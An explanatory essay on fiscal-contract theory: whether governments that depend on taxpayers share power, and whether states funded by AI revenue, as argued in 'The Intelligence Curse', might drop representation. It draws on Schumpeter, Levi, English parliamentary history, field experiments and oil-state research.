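# The Fiscal Contract: Would States Financed by AI Drop Representation?

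## What is the fiscal contract, and why would a ruler trade power for taxes?

The fiscal contract is an exchange, usually unwritten, in which people pay taxes and the state gives them services or a say in government in return. Scholars have used the idea for about a century to explain why some rulers came to share power, and writers on AI have now taken it up. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a government living off AI revenue would no longer need to tax its people's wages, and so would lose its reason to listen to them. Their argument raises the old question of whether rulers listen to people because they need their money.

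*Revenues, State Formation, and the Quality of Governance in Developing Countries* (Moore 2004) gives the ambitious version of the theory, which holds that governments that depend on broad taxes rather than other sources of money tend to accept binding limits on their power and institutions that represent taxpayers. Representation here means any institutional say in government for the people it rules, from an early parliament to universal suffrage. Most of the theory developed from the study of early parliaments, which included landowners and merchants but almost no one else.

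That proposition is about how representation begins. Whether representation would end if a government stopped needing taxes is a separate question, because a parliament may survive for reasons other than those that led a king to summon it. The theorists below mostly address the first question.

### The quarrel over Austria's war debt

By 1917 Austria-Hungary had borrowed enormously to fight the First World War and had no clear way to repay. Rudolf Goldscheid, a Viennese sociologist, published a plan for the debt that year in *State Socialism or State Capitalism*. Wasserman (2023), in *Eccentric Circles*, credits him with creating fiscal sociology, the study of how a state's way of raising money shapes the state and its society, and is shaped by them. Goldscheid saw the debt as a crisis for any state that relies on taxes, and he wanted the state to own productive capital and live on the earnings.

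The economist Joseph Schumpeter answered Goldscheid in *The Crisis of the Tax State* (1918). Schumpeter used "tax state" to mean a state that lives by taxing a private economy it does not own. He thought Austria's tax state could survive because a one-time levy on private wealth would bring the debt down, and ordinary taxation could then continue as before. Goldscheid also backed a levy, though Schumpeter remarked in a note that they understood its meaning quite differently. Goldscheid saw it as a way to transfer property to the state permanently, while Schumpeter saw it as a way to keep the state from becoming a property owner.

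Neither remedy got much of a trial. Schumpeter lasted about seven months as Austria's finance minister in 1919, and inflation soon destroyed most of the debt's value. Later scholars disagree about whose diagnosis was better. *Perpetual Crisis in the Tax State* (Wagner, 2011) sides with Goldscheid, arguing that friction between private and collective property makes the crisis permanent. *Schumpeter's Crisis of the Tax State* (Musgrave, 1992) concludes that both men underestimated how resilient the tax state was and how large a budget it could sustain. Musgrave looks right about solvency, since governments in rich countries now commonly collect a third or more of national income in taxes.

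Goldscheid and Schumpeter both assumed that a state's finances do much to determine what kind of state it is, and that assumption has outlasted their quarrel. Schumpeter quoted with approval Goldscheid's line that "the budget is the skeleton of the state stripped of all misleading ideologies." He expected that a state which replaced taxes with some other income would change its nature, and that the social structure and even people's habits of mind would change with it. A state that absorbed the whole economy, he thought, would stop being a distinct thing at all, because nothing would remain outside it. A state with its own income has less need to ask anyone for money, which is the attraction of Goldscheid's plan and, if the fiscal-contract theorists are right, also its danger.

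### Princes who ran out of money

Schumpeter backed his claim with a history of how the tax state arose, drawn mainly from Germany and Austria. A prince of the fourteenth or fifteenth century had no general right to tax. He lived on dues from the peasants on his own lands, on tolls, mints and mines, and on fees from his courts. His wars were his private business, and he paid for them himself.

Then the prince's costs outgrew his income. He often managed his estates poorly, but Schumpeter thought this the least interesting cause because a better manager could have fixed it. Two other costs came from social changes that no prince could reverse. Nobles who no longer felt bound to him as vassals became dangerous unless he gave them paid posts at court. They also stopped turning up reliably to fight, so he had to hire mercenaries. Around 1500 the Habsburgs drew some 300,000 guilders a year from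 their hereditary lands, far more than neighbouring princes (the Elector of Brandenburg had about 40,000). By Schumpeter's reckoning that would maintain 6,000 foot soldiers or 2,500 battle-ready horses for a year, but the Ottomans could send 250,000 men.

So the prince borrowed, and when nobody would lend to him, he asked the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and townsmen, for money. He conceded that he had no right to it and promised never to ask again, but argued that a Turkish invasion was everyone's problem, a "common exigency" in the English translation. The estates agreed. Schumpeter dates the birth of the state from this agreement, because once the estates had accepted that war was a public concern, no written guarantee could protect them from the next request.

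The estates got good value for their money, at least for a time. They distrusted the prince, so they often spent the funds through their own commissioners and resisted his meddling in tax collection. By the later sixteenth century they ran their own tax administration, and in Styria and Carinthia they used it to pay for schooling. The peasants had no part in the bargain, although Austrian lords could pass some of the tax on to them.

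The arrangement did not last, and Schumpeter's history is much less cheerful than the theory it inspired. Princes all over Europe fought for control of the apparatus that the estates had begun to build. In England the struggle ended with the execution of Charles I, but elsewhere, by Schumpeter's account, the princes won. A need for money explains why a ruler asks for it, but not why he keeps asking once he is strong enough to take it. Moore complains, fairly, that Schumpeter left an approach rather than a theory, with no specific propositions about how fiscal and political change are connected.

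### What a mobile taxpayer can buy

Robert Bates, a political scientist, and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, an economist, offered such a proposition in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* (1985). They took the rise of parliaments in western Europe as their motivating case and modelled it with standard economic tools.

1. A ruler needs revenue and also controls policy: which wars to fight, which trades to protect.
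2. The owners of taxable wealth care about what they have left after tax, and they care about policy too.
3. An owner who dislikes the terms can move or hide his property, and owners differ in how easily they can do this. The usual name for that ease is asset mobility.
4. The ruler therefore collects more from a mobile owner if he can make him willing to pay, and one way to do so is to give him the policy he wants.
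5. The more mobile the assets, the better the bargain their owner can get.

In a made-up example, not taken from Bates and Lien, a merchant and a farmer each own 100, and the ruler taxes wealth at 20%. If the ruler makes no concessions, the merchant moves half his wealth abroad and pays 10, while the farmer cannot move his field and pays 20. If the ruler adopts the merchant's preferred policy, the merchant keeps everything at home and pays 20, so the ruler gains 10. Adopting the farmer's preferred policy instead would gain the ruler nothing, because the farmer already pays in full.

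In symbols, the gain from pleasing an owner is

$$G = t \times m \times W,$$

where $W$ is the owner's wealth, $t$ the tax rate and $m$ the share of the wealth that would leave without a concession. For the merchant this comes to 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, and for the farmer $m$ is zero. A ruler who cares only about revenue gives way whenever $G$ is larger than what the policy costs him. He would grant the merchant something that cost 4, and refuse something that cost 15 and let half the money go.

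Before any deal, the farmer pays twice what the merchant pays but has no influence, because influence in this model comes from being able to stop paying. The ruler could raise the farmer's rate to 30% and collect 30, since the field will still be there next year. Bates and Lien meant their model to cover both who bears a new tax and who gains control over policy, and they presented it as an account of democracy's limitations as well as its origins. Moore describes the same contrast in historical terms. If the king of England treated a London cloth merchant badly, Antwerp or Amsterdam could attract him, while a peasant's only alternatives were flight or armed revolt.

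So far the ruler has made a private deal with one merchant, which doesn't explain why either side would want to bargain collectively through a parliament. Moore treats this as a puzzle, since groups of merchants could have sought special favours from the Crown and left the others to look after themselves.

Part of the answer is that some policies are too expensive for one taxpayer to buy. Suppose ten identical merchants all want a navy to protect their ships, and the navy would cost the ruler 50. One merchant's extra 10 will not persuade him, but all ten together offer 100, which makes the navy worth building. Each merchant, however, would prefer that the other nine paid and he was protected for free. The Austrian estates had this problem. Schumpeter reports that in the early days a grant of taxes bound only the men who had voted for it, so a lord who left before the vote owed nothing. An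 assembly whose majority can bind everyone, including those who are absent, solves the problem for both the merchants and the ruler.

Moore lists further benefits of agreed taxation. The ruler and taxpayers can both plan, because they know roughly what next year's taxes will be. Taxpayers who helped to choose a war are more willing to pay when it goes badly, and their representatives have a motive to look for waste. The two sides may also find policies that enrich them both. For example, pushing Dutch merchants out of North America would bring English merchants more trade and the Crown more customs revenue. In return, the ruler has to give up some power now, while most of the benefits come later.

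The taxpayers also take a risk. Once they have paid for an army, the ruler may use it to collect the next tax without asking. Voting money for short periods gives them some protection, since the ruler has to come back for more, but little against a ruler whose soldiers are already loyal and paid. The model shows why both sides might agree to the bargain. Whether the bargain holds depends on force, which the arithmetic above leaves out, and finding out how often it held requires looking at the historical record of parliaments.

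### Why consent is cheaper than force

The farmer in the example is also more helpless than most real farmers, who could hide grain, lie about the harvest or bribe the assessor. The political scientist Margaret Levi allows for such evasion in her theory of taxation, set out in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her theory, rulers try to raise as much revenue as they can, whatever they plan to spend it on, but they work under three constraints.

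Bargaining power is the first, and it depends on who controls the things a ruler needs, including soldiers and political support as well as money. The merchant's mobility gives him some of this power. Transaction costs are the expense of finding out what people own, agreeing terms, collecting the tax and catching cheats. The discount rate measures how much less the ruler values money next year than money today. If the merchant's fortune holds up, taking 20 a year brings in more than seizing his whole 100 now, but only from the sixth year on. A secure ruler may wait that long, but one who expects to lose his throne by spring will take the 100.

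Transaction costs give the farmer bargaining power. Collecting taxes by force requires assessors and soldiers, and then more people to watch the assessors. Moore notes that coercive taxation also tended to provoke resistance and let collectors keep much of the proceeds. A ruler can save much of this expense if people pay without a fight. Levi calls this quasi-voluntary compliance, because people choose to pay but face punishment if caught refusing.

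To keep paying willingly, taxpayers must believe that the ruler is keeping his side of the bargain and that other people are paying too, because hardly anyone wants to pay while others cheat. Penalties therefore deter cheats and reassure everyone else that cheats will be punished. In Australia, one of Levi's cases, ordinary taxpayers became less willing to comply in the 1970s, when they could see wealthy people escaping income tax through avoidance schemes.

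Levi's theory allows the contract to include many more people than a king and his merchants. A state that taxes millions of modest incomes cannot inspect every household, so it has some reason to keep millions of people reasonably content. That reason may not be strong today, because in many countries employers deduct income tax before paying wages, which leaves employees little to withhold. A self-employed plumber who takes cash can withhold tax more easily. Levi herself expected rulers to aim their concessions at large taxpayers where they could, which makes her theory closer to Bates and Lien's.

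Isaac Martin, Ajay Mehrotra and Monica Prasad tried to broaden the subject again in *The New Fiscal Sociology* (2009), a volume they edited. They gave more weight than the modellers had to informal institutions, such as habits of trust, and to the order in which things happen. For example, a tax that people accept in wartime may remain in force long after the war. They still treated consent to taxation as a collective bargain, in which people give up resources for public goods that make the whole society more productive. Prichard (2015), in *Looking forward*, places the volume in a long line of work on taxation and state-building, alongside newer research on why resource-rich countries are so often badly governed. The new fiscal sociologists' account is more realistic than the modellers' formulas for who wins concessions, but it is less precise and much harder to prove wrong, because trust,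 sequence and context all matter in it.

### Services or a say

Most of the theory so far concerns concessions, which need not be votes. In "The Fiscal Contract" (2005), the political scientist Jeffrey Timmons reasoned that if states trade benefits for revenue, they should serve whichever groups pay. Rich people most want the state to protect their property, while poorer people have more use for basic public services. A state that relies on progressive taxes, which fall mainly on the rich, should therefore be good at protecting property, and one that relies on regressive taxes, such as those on everyday purchases, should be good at providing basic services.

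Timmons tested this on data from about ninety countries between 1975 and 1999 and found the pattern he expected. The result challenges the view that taxing the rich is the natural way to pay for the poor. The correlation is consistent with a fiscal contract but doesn't prove one, because the causation could run the other way. Secure property attracts investors, whose profits a government can then tax. A government that has already decided to build clinics may introduce a sales tax because it is the quickest way to pay for them.

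Even if the contract is real, taxpayers receive services under it, and an autocrat could provide these, with sound courts for the rich and vaccinations for the poor, without ever holding an election. The merchant in the example likewise got the policy he wanted but no seat anywhere. Moore (2023), in *Tax and the Governance Dividend*, combines both outcomes in the general proposition that governments dependent on broad taxation will be more responsive to citizens' needs and more likely to let citizens' representatives share in governing. He thinks this is probably valid in broad historical perspective. But a government can respond to citizens' needs without sharing power, so the two outcomes need separate evidence.

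Taxpayers most likely hold out for a say because they distrust the ruler. A ruler who builds a harbour this year can let it silt up once he has collected the taxes, even if he promised to dredge it. A seat in an assembly that controls next year's money gives taxpayers leverage over him that the harbour does not. The Austrian estates insisted on their own commissioners because they did not believe the prince would spend the money as he had promised.

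If that is right, taxpayers will find it harder to win a say in government than to win services, and a ruler will try to offer services first. He will also prefer to offer them to taxpayers separately rather than as a group. Moore warns that governments can use their control over tax collection to divide their citizens. In the example of the ten merchants, a ruler who can keep the two richest happy with private favours may never have to negotiate with all ten together.

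## Has needing taxpayers and soldiers led rulers to share power?

Most of the theory comes from the history of one country, England. Its kings ran short of money through much of the seventeenth century, and by 1700 they governed alongside a parliament that controlled taxes and borrowing. Scholars disagree about whether the shortage led to that control. They also disagree about what role money played in parliament's creation more than four hundred years earlier.

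### England after 1688

When the Stuarts took the English throne in 1603, a king had to pay for ordinary government out of his own income, and he asked Parliament for extra taxes mainly in wartime. That income was too small. In 1617, for example, James I took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. He and his son Charles I sold the remaining Crown lands to cover such gaps, which made the next gap larger. They also broke promises, and North and Weingast (1989) give several examples in *Constitutions and Commitment*. James sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number, and then created so many that the price fell to £220. In 1617 he borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, which the lenders got back in 1628, three years after his death.

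Nobody willingly lends to a king who did not repay last time. North and Weingast argue that this may restrain a secure king, but not one who is losing a war and so has, in Levi's terms, a high discount rate. Kings most need to borrow during wars, and lenders can foresee that they may not be repaid. A king would therefore do better if he could give up the power to cheat his lenders, because only then would they lend him large sums.

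In 1688 James II lost his throne, and Parliament gave it to William III and Mary on new terms. The king could no longer raise a tax or change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent, and Parliament could veto and audit spending. The king also could no longer dismiss judges at will, and each new long-term loan came with a tax to pay the interest. Because Parliament represented people with wealth, a king who wanted to default now needed the agreement of people much like his lenders. William had reason to accept these terms because Parliament voted him enough money for a major war against France.

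Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. Annual spending rose from £1.8 million to £7.9 million. The government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693 and 3% on some loans in the 1730s.

Critics have mostly attacked the evidence on interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved with Dutch rates. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that lenders deal with an untrustworthy ruler mainly by lending him less, because charging him a higher rate gives him more reason to default. The amount borrowed is then a better test than the interest rate, and England went from no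 long-term debt before 1693 to £29.6 million in 1715. Cox's reply is convincing, but it also means that the fall in interest rates was always weak evidence.

Cox thinks the Stuarts' real offence was evading Parliament, and that the most important change after 1688 was in how long its grants of money lasted. James II had most of his revenue for life. William got the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for a year, so he always had a deadline coming. Cox measures Parliament's threat as the share of royal income it could cut off, discounted for the wait:

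$$\text{threat} = \frac{T}{(1+r)^{n}\,(P+T)}$$

Here $T$ is the yearly income that Parliament can let lapse, $P$ the yearly income it cannot withhold, $n$ the number of years left on the grant and $r$ the king's discount rate. Suppose a king has 100 a year, 60 of it from a temporary grant, and discounts the future at 10%. Parliament's threat to let the grant lapse is worth 28% of his income if the grant has eight years left, and 55% if it has one. Cox estimates the real figure at about 7% for James II and 69% for William.

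Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700. The war with France had ended in 1697, so fighting alone does not explain the increase, although the government still had war debts to pay.

William's need for money strengthened a parliament that already existed. Charles I had earlier come close to not needing Parliament's money. In the 1630s he raised customs duties without its consent, almost balanced his books, and ruled for eleven years without calling it, until a war with Scotland forced him to ask it for money. North and Weingast add that his opponents would probably have failed if he had kept a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. After 1688 Parliament made it illegal for the king to keep one without its consent.

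### Nobles who had to attend

None of this explains why Charles had a parliament to avoid. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, points out that Parliament had taken its basic form by 1295. The other common example of a bargain over taxes is Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215. John was weak that year because he had just lost a war in France, but he had been squeezing his barons for money for almost two decades, using what was already the most centralised government in Europe. Only two of the charter's sixty-three articles dealt with taxation, and later versions dropped both.

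Boucoyannis argues that English kings could build a parliament because they were strong enough to make people come. All land ultimately belonged to the Crown, so nobles who held land owed the king their attendance and risked a penalty if they stayed away. The king also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to commit everyone at home, so that no community could later disown a tax its representatives had agreed to. At first, people did not see this as a privilege. Sending a knight could cost his county twice the daily wage for military service, and few early representatives served again. By the early 1400s, however, outsiders wanted the seats enough that Parliament passed laws to keep them out.

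The nobles mattered most because only they could resist a king over the long run. The Scholars Strategy Network's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake* gives Boucoyannis's figures for more than five hundred English nobles active between 1200 and 1350. Nine in ten owed military service, and more than 30% had lost estates or rights, at least temporarily, for failing in their duties to the Crown. At any given time, more than a fifth were behind on their taxes. Three-quarters attended Parliament, and she thinks they went because the king was already taking their money and they wanted to watch what he did with it.

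If parliaments grew out of bargaining by weak kings, they should have been strongest where subjects could bargain hardest, whereas Boucoyannis's argument implies that they should have been strongest where kings could already tax the powerful. France is a good test because its assemblies bargained much harder than England's. Some French assemblies got their taxes refunded when an expected war did not happen. In 1355 the Estates offered money for defence on condition that they met regularly, controlled how officials collected and spent it, and took part in government. The deal failed because the nobles did not comply. French delegates also often claimed that they could not decide without first consulting their communities. After 1614, kings did not call the national assembly again until 1789. In Castile, 130 towns sent representatives to the assembly of 1295, but the Crown could not tax the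 nobles, and the towns were too weak to resist the Crown alone.

The comparison supports Boucoyannis's account of the origins of parliaments. It fits poorly with Bates and Lien's theory, which gives the most influence to owners of mobile wealth, because the towns of Castile had many merchants and their assembly still declined. But Boucoyannis probably understates the role of bargaining, even in England. Between 1237 and 1258 the barons refused all ten grants that Henry III requested. She explains this as a reaction to the sums he had already taken, which may be true, but barons who could refuse a king ten times had some leverage over him. John, too, could extract money, but he granted a charter only after he lost a war. Parliament most likely arose because a ruler could draw on everyone's wealth and still ran short of money. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining mattered once Parliament existed.

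Her argument also implies that if elites were no longer taxed, they might lose their reason to attend assemblies and hold the ruler to account, and the assemblies could then decay for lack of powerful members. In the usual version of the theory, the ruler loses his reason to consult taxpayers because he no longer needs them.

Rulers could also respond to taxpayers without giving them seats in a parliament. In *No Taxation Without Administration*, Slantchev and Kravitz (2018) note that kings had only a vague idea of what their subjects owned. In their model, a revolt is believable evidence that a tax is too high because rebels suffer for taking part, and a king may lower the tax even after crushing them. As officials got better at assessing wealth, taxes could rise while revolts became rarer, even without a parliament. Slantchev and Kravitz cite a count of 35 tax revolts in France between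 1514 and 1675, a period in which the national assembly disappeared.

### The price of government

The political scientist Michael Ross tested whether the pattern holds more widely in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's regime from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and tested two explanations. If people demand a say simply because they resent high taxes, then taxes as a share of GDP should predict a move towards democracy. If they instead compare what they pay with what they receive, then taxes as a share of government spending should predict it.

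Two governments could each collect 20% of GDP in taxes but spend different amounts. If the first spends 25% of GDP, taxes cover 80% of its spending. If the second has other income and spends 33%, taxes cover only about 60%. The tax burden is the same in both countries, but citizens of the first pay more for each unit of government they get.

Ross found that taxes as a share of GDP had no significant effect on democracy, but countries where taxes came to cover more of government spending did tend to become more democratic afterwards. This suggests that people judge taxes by what the government provides in return, rather than simply resenting them. They seem to tolerate heavy taxes that pay for a lot of government, and to object when taxes rise without government providing more, or when it provides less for the same taxes.

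This is only a correlation, even though the tax figures come from earlier years than the regime scores. The share of government spending covered by taxes can rise because taxes went up or because spending collapsed. A debt crisis, for example, may force a dictator to cut spending and also turn businessmen and army officers against him. The tax share would rise and democracy might follow, but the crisis would have caused both. A government might also start to rely on taxes because reformers had already gained influence inside it.

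### A tax campaign in Kananga

Taxing people at random would avoid this problem, and in 2016 one government came close to doing so. The provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, wanted to collect property tax across the city of Kananga, where hardly anyone had ever paid it. It agreed to choose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. In those neighbourhoods, collectors went from door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for payment on the spot. In the others, owners still had to go to the tax ministry to pay. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weigel compared the two groups and found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

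Weigel then measured whether residents tried to influence the government by attending public meetings with officials or leaving an anonymous evaluation in a box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The campaign raised participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 16% of residents to 21%. The effect showed no sign of fading over the period he studied, an average of eight months after collection.

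People who paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who did not, but people on the register were more likely to, which suggests that many residents were bargaining before they paid. One person at a meeting complained that the government did nothing about erosion, then asked, "So why should we pay?" But some people came who had already paid and so had no payment to withhold. Weigel thinks the campaign may also have convinced residents that the government was more capable than they had believed, and so more worth talking to. His evidence on motives is weaker than his evidence that the campaign had an effect, because nobody randomised who registered or paid within a neighbourhood.

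In Kananga, as in Boucoyannis's England, the state imposed a tax first and demands followed. The experiment measured what citizens asked for but did not test whether officials gave up any power in response. The government hosted the meetings and could have listened without changing anything. The experiment also did not remove a tax to see whether participation fell. A summary from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) adds that many residents were facing the tax for the first time, so the results cannot show how people respond once they are used to it.

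Officials might not concede much. Moore cites figures from six African countries where tax exemptions equalled about a third of the taxes collected. Politicians often grant exemptions in secret, which lets them reward large firms one at a time. He also reports fieldwork in Vietnam in which small businesses complain that big ones seek private exemptions, leaving business associations too weak to bargain for everyone.

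### Soldiers and votes

Rulers have needed soldiers as well as taxes. European states began conscripting ordinary men in large numbers in the late eighteenth century, and by the First World War they needed millions. Some argue that this widened the franchise, for both moral and practical reasons. Denying the vote to a man who may have to die for his country is hard to justify, and a man who feels cheated may desert or fight badly.

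Britain in 1918 is a well-documented case. Before the war, about four in ten British men had no vote. Parliament introduced conscription in 1916, and two years later, while still at war, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. The same law took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years, which strongly suggests that Parliament was rewarding service.

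Other parts of the law fit that reading less well. It gave the vote to many women, but only to those over 30, which left out most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. It also applied to Ireland, where the government never managed to enforce conscription. And Britain had already extended the franchise in 1867 and 1884, when it had a volunteer army. The war probably sped up a change that also had other causes.

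Some of the better statistical evidence concerns taxes rather than votes. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that income tax rates on the rich rose much further around the First World War in countries that had raised mass armies. Soldiers and their families apparently got something in return for their sacrifice, but it was a policy, like the navy that the ten merchants wanted, and a government can grant a policy without extending the vote.

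Autocrats have also conscripted on a huge scale. Prussia made military service universal in 1814, and its king promised a representative assembly the following year, but Prussians got an elected national parliament only after the revolution of 1848 began. Russia adopted general conscription in 1874 and had no elected parliament until 1906, again after a revolution. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without holding a free election. A conscript is in some ways more like the farmer in the earlier example than the merchant, because he cannot easily leave and his officers can shoot him if he tries. Conscripts have the most bargaining power when so many refuse orders at once that nobody is left to punish them.

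Rulers may avoid that danger by needing fewer soldiers. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, traced the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression, among them the breech-loading rifle, the machine gun and the combat helicopter. They spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, so a ruler could often buy modern arms before his country had a modern economy. Hariri and Wingender found that these weapons held back democratisation, using data on all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. A dictator may buy more guns because he expects an uprising, so they used a statistical technique meant to separate the effect of the weapons from the politics behind the purchase.

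Wingender told Scientia, a science publisher, that autocrats with cheap, effective arms need less money and fewer loyal men, so they have less reason to offer representation in return for taxes or conscription. If so, buying such arms weakens the bargaining power of both taxpayers and soldiers. The finding concerns countries becoming democratic, and it is much weaker evidence on whether an established democracy would collapse once its government had such weapons. Even the best-armed ruler in the data still needed helicopter pilots who were willing to fire.

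## What happens when a government's money does not come from its citizens?

A ruler who buys helicopters instead of raising a mass army still has to pay for them. Most governments do this by taxing their own people, but some get much of their money from oil, minerals or foreign aid. Their history is the best evidence on governments that hardly need taxpayers. But most of these governments were autocracies before the money arrived, so we know more about whether such money prevents democracy from emerging than about whether it ends an existing democracy.

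### The rentier state

In economics, rent is the income from controlling a scarce asset beyond what it takes to keep that asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to find and pump, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. In 1970 the economist Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used "rentier state" to mean a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. Under his definition, the rent goes directly to the state, and only a few people do the work that brings it in. A country that exports coffee would not qualify, because thousands of farmers grow the crop and earn their living from it.

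Luciani argued that a state that can fund itself from oil has little need to tax, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in government. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tried to separate this from the other ways oil could help an autocrat. The government can use oil money to buy loyalty with jobs, subsidies and favours, and to hire more police and soldiers. A country can also grow rich on oil while few of its people move into the industrial and service jobs that, according to modernisation theory, give workers the skills and independence to stand up to their rulers.

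Only the first channel, low taxes, works through the fiscal contract. A dictator who taxed heavily and also had oil could still buy loyalty and hire police, so making him more dependent on taxes would not necessarily weaken him.

Ross used much the same data as in his later study of taxes. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's score on the 0–10 democracy scale by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which is consistent with Beblawi's definition. Ross then added a measure of each channel to see how much of oil's apparent effect it accounted for. The share of revenue from taxes accounted for 17%, government spending 7% and military spending 6%.

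The method is crude and its data were patchy, but on these numbers the fiscal contract accounts for a fairly small part of oil's effect. The tax effect also faded within two or three years, which is odd if taxes work by slowly building institutions.

### Merchants in the Gulf and riots in Jordan

Kuwait before oil was close to what Bates and Lien modelled. Its rulers depended on customs duties and on pearl merchants, who owned boats and could leave. Around 1910 Sheikh Mubarak raised the merchants' taxes, and several of the richest sailed to Bahrain. Mubarak withdrew the taxes and sent envoys to persuade them to return. In 1938 the merchants set up an elected council to share in governing. Mubarak's third successor dissolved it after about six months.

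Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), the political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwait's merchants largely withdrew from politics, but they benefited because the ruling family gave them contracts and protected their businesses. Qatar's merchants were fewer and less influential, and they got worse terms.

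Kuwait's later history fits the theory less well. Its elected National Assembly dates from 1963, long after oil had freed its rulers from relying on taxes. Iraq had claimed the whole country in 1961, and the ruling family wanted support at home. The assembly could embarrass ministers and block laws, but the emir did not need it to vote him taxes, so $T$ in Cox's formula for parliamentary threat was close to zero. Emirs suspended the assembly in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

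Jordan's government relied partly on aid from Arab oil states, and that aid shrank in the 1980s as oil prices fell. In April 1989, under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, the government raised the prices of fuel and other goods. The increases cost households money, much as a new tax would have. Riots broke out in the south. King Hussein dismissed his prime minister, and in November Jordan held its first general election in 22 years.

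The timing fits the fiscal contract, but the king kept the power to choose prime ministers and dissolve parliament. The riots may also have mattered more than the revenue. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, thought harsh taxation in the region had often produced revolts but rarely demands for democracy.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a weakness in his statistics, because countries differ in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, and oil states might be undemocratic for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. Economists often use this kind of comparison, called fixed effects, to account for such differences.

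Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their resource income rose. They found no general tendency to do so. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight appeared to have become less democratic because of them, 19 had become more democratic as resource income rose, and 26 had no clear pattern.

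Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that the long period hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the rent from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them. By one estimate Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil helps autocrats by giving them money, it could hardly have helped them much before this change.

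They also objected to comparing oil states only with their own past. An oil state may have become a little more democratic since the 1970s and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil. The table gives the yearly likelihood of a transition to democracy. A country counts as an oil producer if its oil income was above $100 per person.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
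| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

The gap opened because other countries began to democratise more than twice as fast, while the rate for oil producers barely changed. Andersen and Ross think oil money helped autocrats survive a wave of democratisation that removed others. They found a similar break after about 1980 when they used fixed effects, so lasting differences between countries cannot explain it.

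They are right about the comparison group, and after 1980 the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks oil is harmless. Their case for blaming the nationalisations is weaker, and they admit they cannot prove it for lack of reliable data. The wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s had causes of its own, including the collapse of Soviet power in eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the year they choose for the break. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984.

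Both sides mostly measured how much oil a country produced, but the theory is about how governments get their money. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) used a new dataset that separates ordinary taxes from oil revenue and other non-tax income. It estimated that an otherwise average autocracy in the developing world had a 4.2% chance of becoming a democracy in a given year if its non-tax revenue was 2% of GDP, a 1.6% chance if it was 10%, and a 0.4% chance if it was 20%.

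The results for taxes were much less clear. Higher taxes most often made no detectable difference to democracy, though some methods suggested that they helped it and others that they harmed it. This is a problem for the fiscal contract, which implies that taxes should help. Non-tax revenue could harm democracy entirely through patronage and police. Prichard and colleagues point out that a real bargain might be hard to detect, because a government may grant elections in order to raise taxes later, or may give way after taxpayers have refused to pay and revenue has fallen. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

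The revised study, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018), describes the harm as slow and mainly from oil. Governments are better at raising revenue from oil than from other minerals.

### Democracies that found oil

Norway had been a democracy for generations when drillers found a giant oilfield in its waters in 1969. By 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP, which put Norway between Syria and Iran in Ross's ranking of oil-reliant states. Its democracy did not suffer. The government puts its oil income in a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend only about the fund's expected return each year.

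Norwegians also kept paying some of the highest taxes in the world. Although Norway is a democracy that received a lot of oil money, it is therefore a poor test of what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers.

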